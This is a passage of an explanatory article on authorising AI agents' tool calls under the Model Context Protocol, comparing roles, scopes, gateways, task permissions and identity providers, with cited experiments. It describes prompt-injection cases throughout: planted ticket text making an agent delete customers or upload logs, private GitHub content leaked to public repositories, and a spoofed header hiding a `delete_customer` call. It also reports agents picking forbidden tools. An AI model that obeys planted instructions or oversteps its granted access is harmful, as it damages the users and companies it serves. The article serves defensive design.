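The hidden text in the complaint can no longer make the assistant delete the customer. Ana can still delete customers herself in the company's ordinary software. The drawback is that Ines now has to issue refunds by hand. In Kumar and colleagues' gateway, by contrast, an agent inherits its user's whole role.

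The rule is harder to apply when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the support assistant hands Ines's refund to a refunds agent which, unlike the assistant, has the right to call `create_refund`. Under the token exchange standard, the payments service should consider only Ines and the refunds agent, and both have the right. A misled support assistant could then obtain a refund that it is not allowed to issue itself. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should narrow at each step, so the assistant's limits should also bind any agent it calls. That would prevent the misuse, but it would also stop the assistant from delegating legitimate refunds. To allow those, the company would have to approve the delegation explicitly, perhaps with a limit on the amount.

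### What MCP offers now

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a token's scopes can express the agent's limits. The company's login service could refuse to give the support assistant any scope for refunds, so none of the assistant's tokens would cover them. The server would still have to look up the user's roles. MCP's security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without any authorisation logic on the server as a common mistake.

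The scopes also need to be as fine-grained as the table. If the administrator defines only `customers:read` and `customers:write`, then `customers:write` probably covers both updating and deleting a customer. *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server*, Apollo GraphQL's documentation for a commercial product, shows one way to separate them. In its example, a tool that fetches a user needs `user:read`, and one that deletes a user needs both `user:write` and `admin`.

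If the assistant calls `create_refund` without the right scope, the server's refusal should look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="refunds:create",
                  resource_metadata="https://tickets.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added this way of asking for consent in stages. The client requests a new token that covers both the missing scope and the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps its access to tickets. Ines approves the request in her browser, and the client tries the call again. An unattended agent may abandon the call instead.

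The login service determines how firm the agent's limit is. If Ines can approve `refunds:create` herself, the limit is only a confirmation prompt, and people approve most prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. To enforce a limit that Ines can't lift, the login service has to refuse the assistant that scope even if she approves it.

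Clients have also been slow to support staged consent. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user reported in February that the coding tool Cursor offered no way to approve a wider scope, so users had to log out and start again. Another developer complained in *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec* that OpenAI's guidance for building apps differed from MCP's method. These are individual reports, but they suggest why developers might request broad scopes at the start. MCP's rules can also lead to broad requests. If a server doesn't tell the client which scopes it needs, the client should request every scope the server advertises, so a server that advertises all its scopes may receive a token that permits everything.

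### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

An MCP server can also give different users different lists of tools, so Ines's list could leave out `delete_customer`. Before July 2026, a list could change during a session. Alexander gives the example of a database server that added the tools `query` and `list_tables` after a client called `connect_database`.

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July revision stopped tool lists from varying between connections. They may still vary with the authorisation sent with each request, so servers can still filter them by user or scope. The database server now has to list `query` from the start and refuse calls to it until the caller supplies the identifier of an open connection. Alexander's main reason for the change was efficiency, since clients couldn't safely reuse a list that might differ in the next session.

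Clients and shared caches can now keep tool lists for longer, which matters when a list depends on the user. Each list is labelled `public` or `private`, which determines whether a shared cache may store it. If a server labels Ana's list `public`, a cache could give it to Ines. A stored list may also be out of date, so Ana's assistant might still offer `delete_customer` for a few minutes after she stops being a team leader.

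Neither problem is serious if the server checks every call, because a tool list only affects which tools the model is shown. Anyone who knows a tool's name can call it by hand, and text planted in a ticket can mention an unlisted tool. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to implement access controls, whichever tools they list.

Hiding tools can also interfere with staged consent. The server signals that a call needs a wider scope by refusing it, but the model won't call a tool that isn't listed. A sensible compromise is to hide the tools a person's roles will never permit and list those the person could unlock by approving another scope.

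### Where the table stops working

The support desk's table works because each tool has one fixed effect. One of MCP's own examples, `execute_sql`, accepts any query as text, so it could create, read, update or delete data, and no single label fits it. The same is true of a tool that runs shell commands, which could also send files to another computer. *RATION* (2026), a system for controlling agents' access, adds an "execute" label alongside "read" and "write". That flags the tool as risky but doesn't help the server decide whether a particular command is safe. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a checker that tests calls against formal rules, stops any call whose effect it can't model. Such calls made up 13% of those it stopped on one set of tests, which included attacks on the agent.

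Some tools combine a few known operations. For example, a `manage_ticket` tool might take an `action` argument set to `view`, `close` or `delete`. The administrator could give permission for each action separately or split the tool into three. After a split, the `close_ticket` tool would still give read access if its reply contained the whole ticket, including the customer's address.

Many rules depend on a tool call's arguments. Ines may close her own team's tickets, for example, and the company might want to limit her refunds to £100. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises scopes for covering a type of operation, such as making a transfer, but not its amount or recipient. MCP allows a server to demand different scopes for different arguments, so a larger refund could need `refunds:large`. But a separate scope for every team and amount would quickly become unmanageable.

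A tool call may not contain the fact that determines whether it should be allowed. For example, you can't tell from the number 5107 that the ticket belongs to the fraud team. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on cases where the rule depended on facts the agent couldn't see. The agents broke the rule in 286 of 300 risky cases, and in 122 when the policy was in the prompt. A server or database that holds the missing fact can apply the rule directly, as row-level security does for ticket 5107.

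Permission can also depend on what has already happened, which a role table does not record. *LEANGUARD* stopped 411 calls for coming at the wrong point in a task, mostly because the agent had acted before authenticating a customer or reading the record.

Calls that are each permitted may together produce a result that the company forbids. Suppose the £100 limit applies to each refund, and an agent issues 50 refunds of £90 to the same customer. Every call passes, but the customer receives £4,500. The server could prevent this by keeping a running total, but Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined calls as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. *RATION* partly addresses the problem by setting thresholds for the number of calls an agent may make in a task.

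Combinations are harder to control when the calls go to different systems. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe a customer who writes a support ticket instructing the agent to collect the company's logs and upload them to an outside address. The agent may have permission to read tickets, read logs and upload files. Each server would approve its own part without information about the others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the concern to permissions that a company has spread over several agents.

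A role covers a whole job, while an agent usually works on one task at a time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "email Alice an update" with "summarize unread emails". An assistant needs to send email for the first request but not for the second, where permission to send mainly helps an attacker who has planted instructions in the inbox. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves to the tools a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

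### One consent for every repository

A weakness in GitHub's MCP server combined several of these problems. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which may be public or private. The NSA, citing research by the security company Invariant Labs, reports that users granted the server's tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which let the tools read and write in both kinds of repository. A malicious or compromised tool could read confidential content in a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user realising.

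A role table like the support desk's would not have prevented this. A software developer needs to read private repositories and write to public ones, so a `developer` role would include both. Marking the tools "read" and "create" would not have helped, because the harm came from copying between the two kinds of repository.

If the user had consented more narrowly, by giving the agent a token for one public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones. The company could also have allowed access to both kinds of repository but blocked the agent from writing anywhere public once it had read private content. That rule is stricter than a role because it depends on what the agent has already read.

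GitHub's own automated agents now work under tighter limits, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Their MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permission checks makes any changes, and an allow-list determines which tools an agent can see. The agent therefore can't directly publish what it has read, but the separate job still has to check for private text before publishing.

### Alternatives to roles

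Other access-control models suit cases that roles handle badly. In attribute-based access control, a rule can depend on facts about the user, the record, the action or the circumstances, such as the amount of a refund. In relationship-based access control, a rule depends on a connection, such as Ines's membership of the team that owns the ticket. Either can replace a long list of narrow roles, but the server has to get facts such as the ticket's team from a trusted source, not from the AI model.

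Permissions for a single task go further. Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, checks each call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. Suppose Ines asks her assistant to close ticket 4821 and tell the customer. The rules might be:

```
allow close_ticket   when ticket_id = 4821
allow send_message   when ticket_id = 4821
refuse everything else
```

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate formal-logic solver checks whether each change would permit any new call. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect automatically, while any that widen them need approval. A planted instruction may lead the model to propose a wider rule, but that rule won't take effect without approval.

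The weakness is that a person or model has to write the rules correctly. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that it didn't. Even an expert may be unable to find a single narrowest permission, because two scopes may each cover a task without either being narrower than the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the published scopes for 517 Google APIs. Google lists the scopes that authorise each operation and lets the developer choose any one of them.

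A capability token is a credential that itself grants a specific right. It can include restrictions, and its holder can add more before passing it on. Ines's assistant could give another agent a token that permits one refund, for one customer, within the next ten minutes. This suits chains of agents because authority shrinks at each step. But the payments service must be able to interpret every restriction, and a thief can use the token unless it is tied to its holder. Surapani and colleagues also mention Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client request permission for a particular transaction instead of a general scope. That may be easier for companies that already use OAuth.

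Leaving enforcement to the database works best for tools such as `execute_sql`, because the database interprets each query and determines which rows it touches. The database still needs the user's verified identity, and it can't control emails, uploads or shell commands on other machines.

| Approach | Example for the support desk | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Support agents may close tickets | Tools with one fixed effect | Too broad for one task |
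| Attributes | Refunds may not exceed £100 | Rules about arguments | Needs reliable facts about each call |
| Relationships | Ines may close tickets that her team owns | Access to individual records | Records of membership must be current |
| Task permissions | This task may close only ticket 4821 | Agents that read outsiders' text | The rules may be wrong |
| Capability tokens | The holder may issue one refund in the next ten minutes | Passing work between agents | Every service must understand the restrictions |
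| Database enforcement | Queries return only the team's rows | Tools that run any SQL | Covers nothing outside the database |

None of these fully solves the problem of permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result. Shi and colleagues describe two systems, FIDES and CaMeL, that come closer by tracking where data came from and where it may go. FIDES needs somebody to label the data sources beforehand, and CaMeL requires changes to the agent's design and makes the agent less useful.

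### What the experiments found

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested whether a model obeys access rules or whether another program has to enforce them. The experiment used 507 tools, grouped into areas such as payments and analytics, and 200 requests designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its area. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. Each model worked under three conditions. It saw all the tools with no guidance, it saw them all along with a list of the ones it could use, or it saw only the permitted ones because a proxy had removed the rest. The table gives the share of requests for which the model chose a forbidden tool:

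| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy also checked each call when it arrived. Uppala calls this attribute-based control, but the proxy only matched an agent's role to permitted groups of tools. The result is therefore good evidence for a role table. The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't choose a tool it doesn't have. The results for prompting are less certain. The models had to choose a tool in every case, which probably raised the figures, and newer models may follow the list better.

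On a single machine with no network delay, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request, against at least half a second for a typical model response. Uppala also tested 140 legitimate requests, and the proxy refused none of the permitted calls. Filtering the tool list can help one model find the right tool and hinder another. With the filtered list instead of the full one, the share of requests Llama completed rose from 73.6% to 82.1%, while Qwen's share fell from 59.3% to 48.6%.

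All of Uppala's violations involved the wrong tool. AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests, contains harder cases in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads while it handles banking, Slack messages, travel or office work. Shi and colleagues found that 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results assumed a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. With a careful human reviewer, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval.

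Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a defence that chose a set of tools for each task but ignored their arguments. The tool-only defence let more attacks through and disrupted more legitimate tasks. This comparison is the best evidence against relying only on a table of permitted tools. If a task needs a payment tool, permission to use it also allows a payment to the attacker.

Rules about arguments have limits too. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into automatic checks, and tests it on AgentDojo with two models. Without the checks, attacks succeeded in 44–47% of banking cases and 59–71% of Slack cases. With them, none of the malicious calls that the benchmark counts went through there. But some harm occurred that the benchmark didn't count. Planted instructions diverted payments to recipients the user already knew, and in nine office cases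 the agent deleted things on the attacker's orders. In a travel case, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy didn't forbid.

More checking can also mean more refusals or longer waits. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a fast permission checker with a language model acting as judge, on 64 normal and 64 attacked tasks. Both worked alongside fixed scope rules, and neither let through any violation that the policy covered. The agent completed 79.7% of normal tasks with the fast checker and 89.1% with the judge. Reviewing a normal task took an average of 1.33 seconds with the checker and 4.80 seconds with the judge. Both take far longer than looking up a role in a table.

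*Beyond OAuth* reports a better result for its own system of task permissions, which allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack in its tests. Perfect scores on a fixed benchmark are encouraging, but attackers can adapt to a defence once they know how it works. All of these results depend partly on which attacks the researchers tried, except those for Uppala's proxy, which works the same way for any request.

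### Are roles enough?

Most companies should probably start with roles, and may not need much else. Many servers have no access checks, so even a simple table of roles and permissions would be an improvement. A company usually has roles for its staff already, and an auditor can review a table of 18 entries in a few minutes. Developers can also design tools to fit the table, for example by splitting `manage_ticket` into three tools, replacing `execute_sql` with a few fixed queries, and offering separate tools for refunds up to £100 and larger ones.

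This approach becomes unwieldy as rules multiply. With five teams and two refund limits, the company would need ten refund tools to do what a single rule about team and amount could do. Splitting tools also would not prevent the GitHub case, where the user legitimately held every right involved.

How much more a company needs depends mainly on what its agents can reach. For an assistant that only reads and closes tickets, a role table, a limit on the agent and the database's rule about teams are probably enough. If an agent reads customers' messages, has access to private records and can send data outside the company, it also needs permissions for each task, and a person should approve unusual transfers.

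## Where should identity be checked: protocol, server, gateway or database?

When Ines's assistant calls `close_ticket`, the call could be checked in four places. The MCP maintainers could write the check into the protocol and require every client and server to carry it out. The ticket server's developer could build it into the server. Her employer could check calls at a gateway in front of all its tool servers, or an administrator could leave the decision to the database. Each place has different information about the call, and a mistake does more damage in some places than in others.

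### Adding identity to the protocol

MCP has a standard place for a token, but none for a role or for the chain of people and agents behind a call. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose an extended version, Secure MCP, that adds both. People, agents, tool servers, models and datasets would all have to register first, and each would receive a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. Client and server would then prove their identities to each other, and every call would carry a security record. For Ines, part of it might look like this:

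```json
"securityContext": {
  "callChainId": "CC-2026-12-04-0042",
  "delegatorChain": [
    {"subjectId": "ines", "subjectType": "user", "role": "support_agent"},
    {"subjectId": "support-assistant", "subjectType": "agent"}
  ],
  "riskLevel": "medium",
  "dataSensitivity": "internal"
}
```

A policy engine, a program that checks calls against a company's rules, would read this record and the tool's security settings. It could allow the call, refuse it, or allow it on conditions such as hiding personal data. The tool server would then write a signed log entry containing the whole chain.

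Such a record would answer the NSA's criticism that MCP has no way to exchange roles, but the calling agent fills it in. The design checks the chain of delegation against the registry, but a misled agent could still enter "low" as the risk level unless the policy engine assessed the risk itself. Secure MCP also ties the record to a session, and MCP no longer has sessions. Hou and colleagues support the design with worked examples but no measurements. Their roadmap still includes reference implementations and a way for organisations with separate registries to work together.

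Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, deals with the other end of the connection. MCP gives a host no standard way to establish whether its owner has approved a tool server. Under this proposal, a server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address, stating who runs it and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before using the server, the host checks:

1. that a key on its own list of trusted signers produced the signature
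2. that the signer may vouch for that level of sensitivity
3. that the level is high enough for the task
4. that the document covers this server's address, if it lists any addresses

The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. In Metere's example, an agent is allowed to search a Gmail account and draft messages. If planted text makes the model request a tool called `delete_everything`, the host refuses the request without sending anything to Google.

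Metere's company, Enclawed, includes the mechanism in its own software, so it is further along than Secure MCP. All 48 of its tests passed. A small language model also generated 27,025 distinct tool names meant to slip past the list, along with 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected every one. These rejections were to be expected, because the host compares names exactly and the model had no signing key. The tests were more useful in exposing a fault in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong address.

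Attested admission would have helped against the malicious servers that stole secrets through MCP's Python kit, because a host would not have connected to an unapproved server. It doesn't identify Ines to the ticket server, and it can't stop an approved server from misusing its tools. It also depends on servers publishing the documents. Google doesn't publish one, so the host relies on a locally signed substitute. Metere therefore wants MCP's maintainers to adopt one format. The paper describes the extension as not yet submitted to them, although its acknowledgements mention a companion proposal, number 2809, in the project's repository.

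The NSA advises developers to sign messages. MCP relies on TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, and TLS secures each connection separately. A call that passes through a gateway uses two connections, and the gateway could change the ticket number between them. A signature inside the message would let the ticket server detect the change. It would also make a stolen bearer token less useful if the server accepted the token only with a signature from the matching key. The agency recommends adding an expiry time and replay protection, so that nobody can resend a captured signed refund request.

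The NSA doesn't specify a format, so a client and server from different makers would have to agree on one. A signature also proves only which key signed the message. If the assistant holds the key, it will sign whatever call the model produces, including one caused by planted text.

### Checking in the tool server

The ticket server is the only one of the four that normally has the verified token, every argument and its stored data together. It can therefore check that a handle such as `ord_7f3k` belongs to the caller, or keep a running total of refunds. A gateway would need its own copy of that data to do the same.

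The drawback is that every developer has to get the check right, and Huang and colleagues' survey shows that they often don't. Shared code reduces the work because one correction to an official kit can fix every server that installs the update. But it also spreads mistakes, as happened with the unbound sessions in the Python kit.

### One gateway for many servers

The company that Kumar and colleagues describe began by leaving identity checks to each server team. Some teams required no login because their servers were "internal only", others gave all callers the same key, and a few built full OAuth logins. To find out which user had run a tool on a particular day, staff had to compare logs from a dozen systems. When an employee left, someone had to ask each team to end their access.

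The gateway replaced this with one login for all the servers. For each call it establishes whether the caller is a person or an automated job, and which kind of credential the system behind the server accepts. Some credentials are available to only one kind of caller:

| Credential for the system behind the server | Person | Automated job |
|---|---|---|
| None, for data that isn't sensitive | Yes | Yes |
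| API key | Yes | Yes |
| OAuth login in a browser | Yes | No |
| The application's own OAuth credentials | No | Yes |
| A machine identity issued by the company's platform | No | Yes |

Both kinds of caller can use the same server address because these restrictions keep an automated job from obtaining a person's credential.

The gateway also accepts several kinds of login. People with a browser use the ordinary OAuth procedure. Somebody working on a remote machine without a browser can approve the login on a second device. An application that already holds a company token can present it, and a simple application can have the gateway run the login for it.

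After an interactive login, the gateway keeps the user's token and gives the client an opaque session identifier instead. This keeps the token off the user's machine and lets the gateway renew it without another login. But the identifier works as a credential, so anyone who copies it could act as the user until the gateway cancels it.

The gateway then sends a token to the server, which uses a shared code library to verify the token's signature, audience and expiry. Kumar and colleagues also divide the authorisation decision. The gateway decides whether Ines may use `close_ticket`, and the ticket service decides whether she may close ticket 5107, which belongs to the fraud team. This works only if the ticket service receives her identity, not just a service account's.

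Kumar and colleagues report that security reviewers could use a single query to find out what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. They also say that removing a departing employee's access now takes one central change. They describe a working system but give no measurements, so their account doesn't show how often the gateway prevented misuse or how much it cost to run.

A gateway protects a server only if nobody can reach that server by another route, and an intruder who takes over the gateway gains the credentials for dozens of systems. The NSA considers security proxies that understand MCP to be immature and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

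### Authorising calls from HTTP headers

To decide whether Ines may use a tool, a gateway needs the name of the tool being called. Before July 2026, that name was only in the body of the message. Reading it took extra processing, which many existing gateways and firewalls couldn't do. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute. Such teams often had to do without the rule because enforcing it meant decoding every message.

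The July revision made the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers compulsory, so the gateway can verify Ines's token, look up her role and compare it with the tool name without opening the body. This creates an opportunity for an attacker, who can put one tool in the header and another in the body:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
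Mcp-Name: get_ticket

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_customer",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "7719"}}}
```

The gateway would find `get_ticket`, which Ines may use, in the header and let the request through. If the server acted on the body alone, it would delete the customer. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400.

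The gateway's decision is then only as reliable as the server's comparison. Servers that follow older revisions don't make that comparison, so the proposal recommends that gateways refuse requests with an older version number or none. Körbächer's sample configuration checks the version only on the route for European traffic, which it recognises by a header. A client that leaves out the header goes to the default route and avoids the check. Körbächer describes the rule as illustrative, and a company that copied it would need to apply it to every route.

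Servers can also ask clients to copy particular arguments into headers. The refund tool's server could ask for the refund amount, so that a gateway could refuse anything above £100. But the model or an attacker may have chosen the value, so the proposal forbids gateways from granting access based on it alone. If a header contains a customer account number, somebody must check it against the user's own permissions. Passwords and personal data shouldn't go in these headers, because network equipment may record them.

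The Model Context Protocol release post says that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but a header alone is only a good basis for refusing a call. To allow one, the gateway also needs a verified caller and a server that compares the header with the body.

Körbächer points out two practical problems with gateways. They often save the result of a token check to avoid repeating it, and if they keep it for 60 seconds, a revoked token can work for up to a minute longer. A gateway that removes the `WWW-Authenticate` header from a refusal also breaks staged consent, because the client doesn't receive the name of the scope it needs.

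### Letting the company's identity provider decide

A gateway can check every call, but it works best for servers the company controls. For tools run by outside firms, MCP has an official extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026. It lets the company set, in its identity provider, which servers an employee may use.

Without the extension, Ines has to log in to every outside server and approve access herself. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, this means many separate logins for each new employee, no central control for the security team, and a risk that somebody connects a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

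Suppose Ines's assistant needs a file from the outside storage company that appeared earlier. The company's administrator has already approved that server for the support team. The login then goes like this:

1. Ines signs in to her assistant through her employer's identity provider. The assistant keeps the signed proof of her login.
2. The assistant sends that proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the storage company's MCP server.
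3. The identity provider checks the administrator's rules, which may depend on Ines's role, her groups or the circumstances of the login. If they allow the access, it signs a short-lived statement.
4. The assistant presents the statement to the storage company's authorisation server, which verifies the signature and issues an ordinary access token.
5. The assistant sends that token with every tool call, as it would after a normal login.

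The signed statement has a long name, Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, usually shortened to ID-JAG. Decoded, it might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ines",
  "aud": "https://auth.storage.example",
  "client_id": "support-assistant",
  "resource": "https://mcp.storage.example",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

Its audience is the storage company's authorisation server, so the assistant can't use it directly at the MCP server. According to the documentation for the official Model Context Protocol Python kit, the MCP server doesn't change. Ines sees no browser window or consent page after her first login.

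The extension avoids the problem token exchange has between companies, because the outside firm already trusts the identity provider that the customer's staff use to sign in to its website. Atlassian, a workplace software company, notes that the outside firm's authorisation server keeps control of the access tokens.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic has added it to Claude, and Microsoft has added it to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The announcement lists seven services whose servers support it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, also lists Datadog, Notion and Slack. These ten services are widely used, but they are a very small share of the thousands of MCP servers on the internet. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the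 text underlying the extension, was still a draft in May.

The extension partly answers the NSA's criticism about roles, because Ines's job role can now determine which servers she reaches and with what scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how this access can change when an employee joins, changes department or leaves. But a token that an outside server has already accepted may still work until it expires.

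The identity provider decides whether to grant access before the first call and receives no information about later calls. It can give Ines access to the storage server but can't detect whether her assistant then reads one file or a thousand. Automatic connection may also increase the harm from planted instructions, because an assistant may start the day connected to every approved server, including some its user would never have chosen. Administrators should therefore approve servers for particular teams.

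### What each place can and can't do

Database enforcement, such as row-level security, is the last check on a call. It can stop a query that every earlier check let through, but it usually depends on the tool server to supply the user's name.

| Place | What it has to go on | What it must trust | Who does the work | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The fields that every call has to carry | Developers to follow the rule, and whoever issues the identities | The maintainers, then every developer | Programs that ignore the rule stay open, and a flaw in the rule spreads to those that follow it |
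| Identity provider | The user, the application and the server requested | Its own login and the administrator's rules | The company's identity team and each outside service | One stolen login may open every approved server |
| Gateway | The caller, the tool and some arguments, or the whole call if it reads the body | Servers to refuse calls that bypass it and to compare headers with bodies | One central team | An intruder may gain credentials for many systems, and an outage cuts off all of them |
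| Tool server | The caller, all arguments and stored data | The issuer of the token and its own code | The developers of each server | Callers may use one another's access on that server |
| Database | The exact operation and the rows affected | The server to supply the right user | The database administrator | Users may read or change rows that they shouldn't |

A company with one tool server gains little from a gateway and should focus on identity checks in the server and the database. With dozens of servers, a gateway saves a lot of repeated work, but each server still has to verify the token and check who owns the data it stores. The identity provider is most useful for outside services, where the company can't change the server's code.

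### Should MCP make the check mandatory?

Authorisation is still optional in MCP, so all of these options leave the decision to the company or the developer. People who want stricter rules can point to the many open servers and unbound sessions that researchers have found. The NSA says MCP has a "flexible and underspecified design" and wants clearer specifications as well as better coding. But it doesn't ask for compulsory authentication, and it addresses most of its advice to the organisations that use MCP.

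Metere argues that if every company invents its own security layer, a server's proof of identity won't work with hosts from other makers, and that only the maintainers can settle on one format. Metere would still make the extension optional in the specification, but switch it on by default in the official kits.

The main arguments against a universal rule are probably also the reasons the clause stayed optional. Some servers are local or public, and OAuth and company gateways can already check callers. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because the maintainers can't inspect servers that other people run.

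Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) accepts that MCP leaves out agent identity, rules for individual calls, chains of delegation and audit records, but argues that a protocol should be narrow. Its strongest point is that an agent can give false answers about its identity and permissions, so the evidence has to come from the systems around it. Tigera sells software that provides these checks, so it benefits if they stay outside the protocol. A narrow protocol makes sense for rules such as refund limits, which differ between companies, but the paper doesn't explain why a server that can issue refunds is allowed to accept calls from strangers.

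The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group under the standards body OASIS, gives some support to both sides. Its first two threat categories are weak authentication and missing access control, and it warns that an attacker who impersonates a client or agent can corrupt the audit trail. It recommends separate identities for agents, secure delegation and logging. But it also says the risks depend on the deployment, and distinguishes between local servers, servers for a single customer and servers shared by many customers. Its tables class 19 of 34 threats as conventional security problems, which suggests that existing practice can deal with much of the danger.

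The coalition's examples also include two cases that a compulsory login would probably not have prevented. In May 2025 a flaw in Asana's MCP server let data cross between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations. Researchers also showed that text planted in a support ticket could make an AI coding tool expose private tables through Supabase's MCP server. Asana's server failed to separate its customers, and Supabase's gave a legitimate user's agent too much access. Zhou and colleagues found that logins themselves can also be faulty.

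A narrower rule would avoid most of the objections. MCP could require any server on a network to refuse tool calls from unidentified callers unless its operator has explicitly marked it as public. Local stdio servers would be exempt, and a company could meet the rule with a gateway. The maintainers' conformance tests could check for compliance. The rule wouldn't stop Ben from using Ana's order, which requires identity binding, but it would protect a customer database that an operator left open by accident. The official kits could apply the same rule by default without waiting for a new revision.
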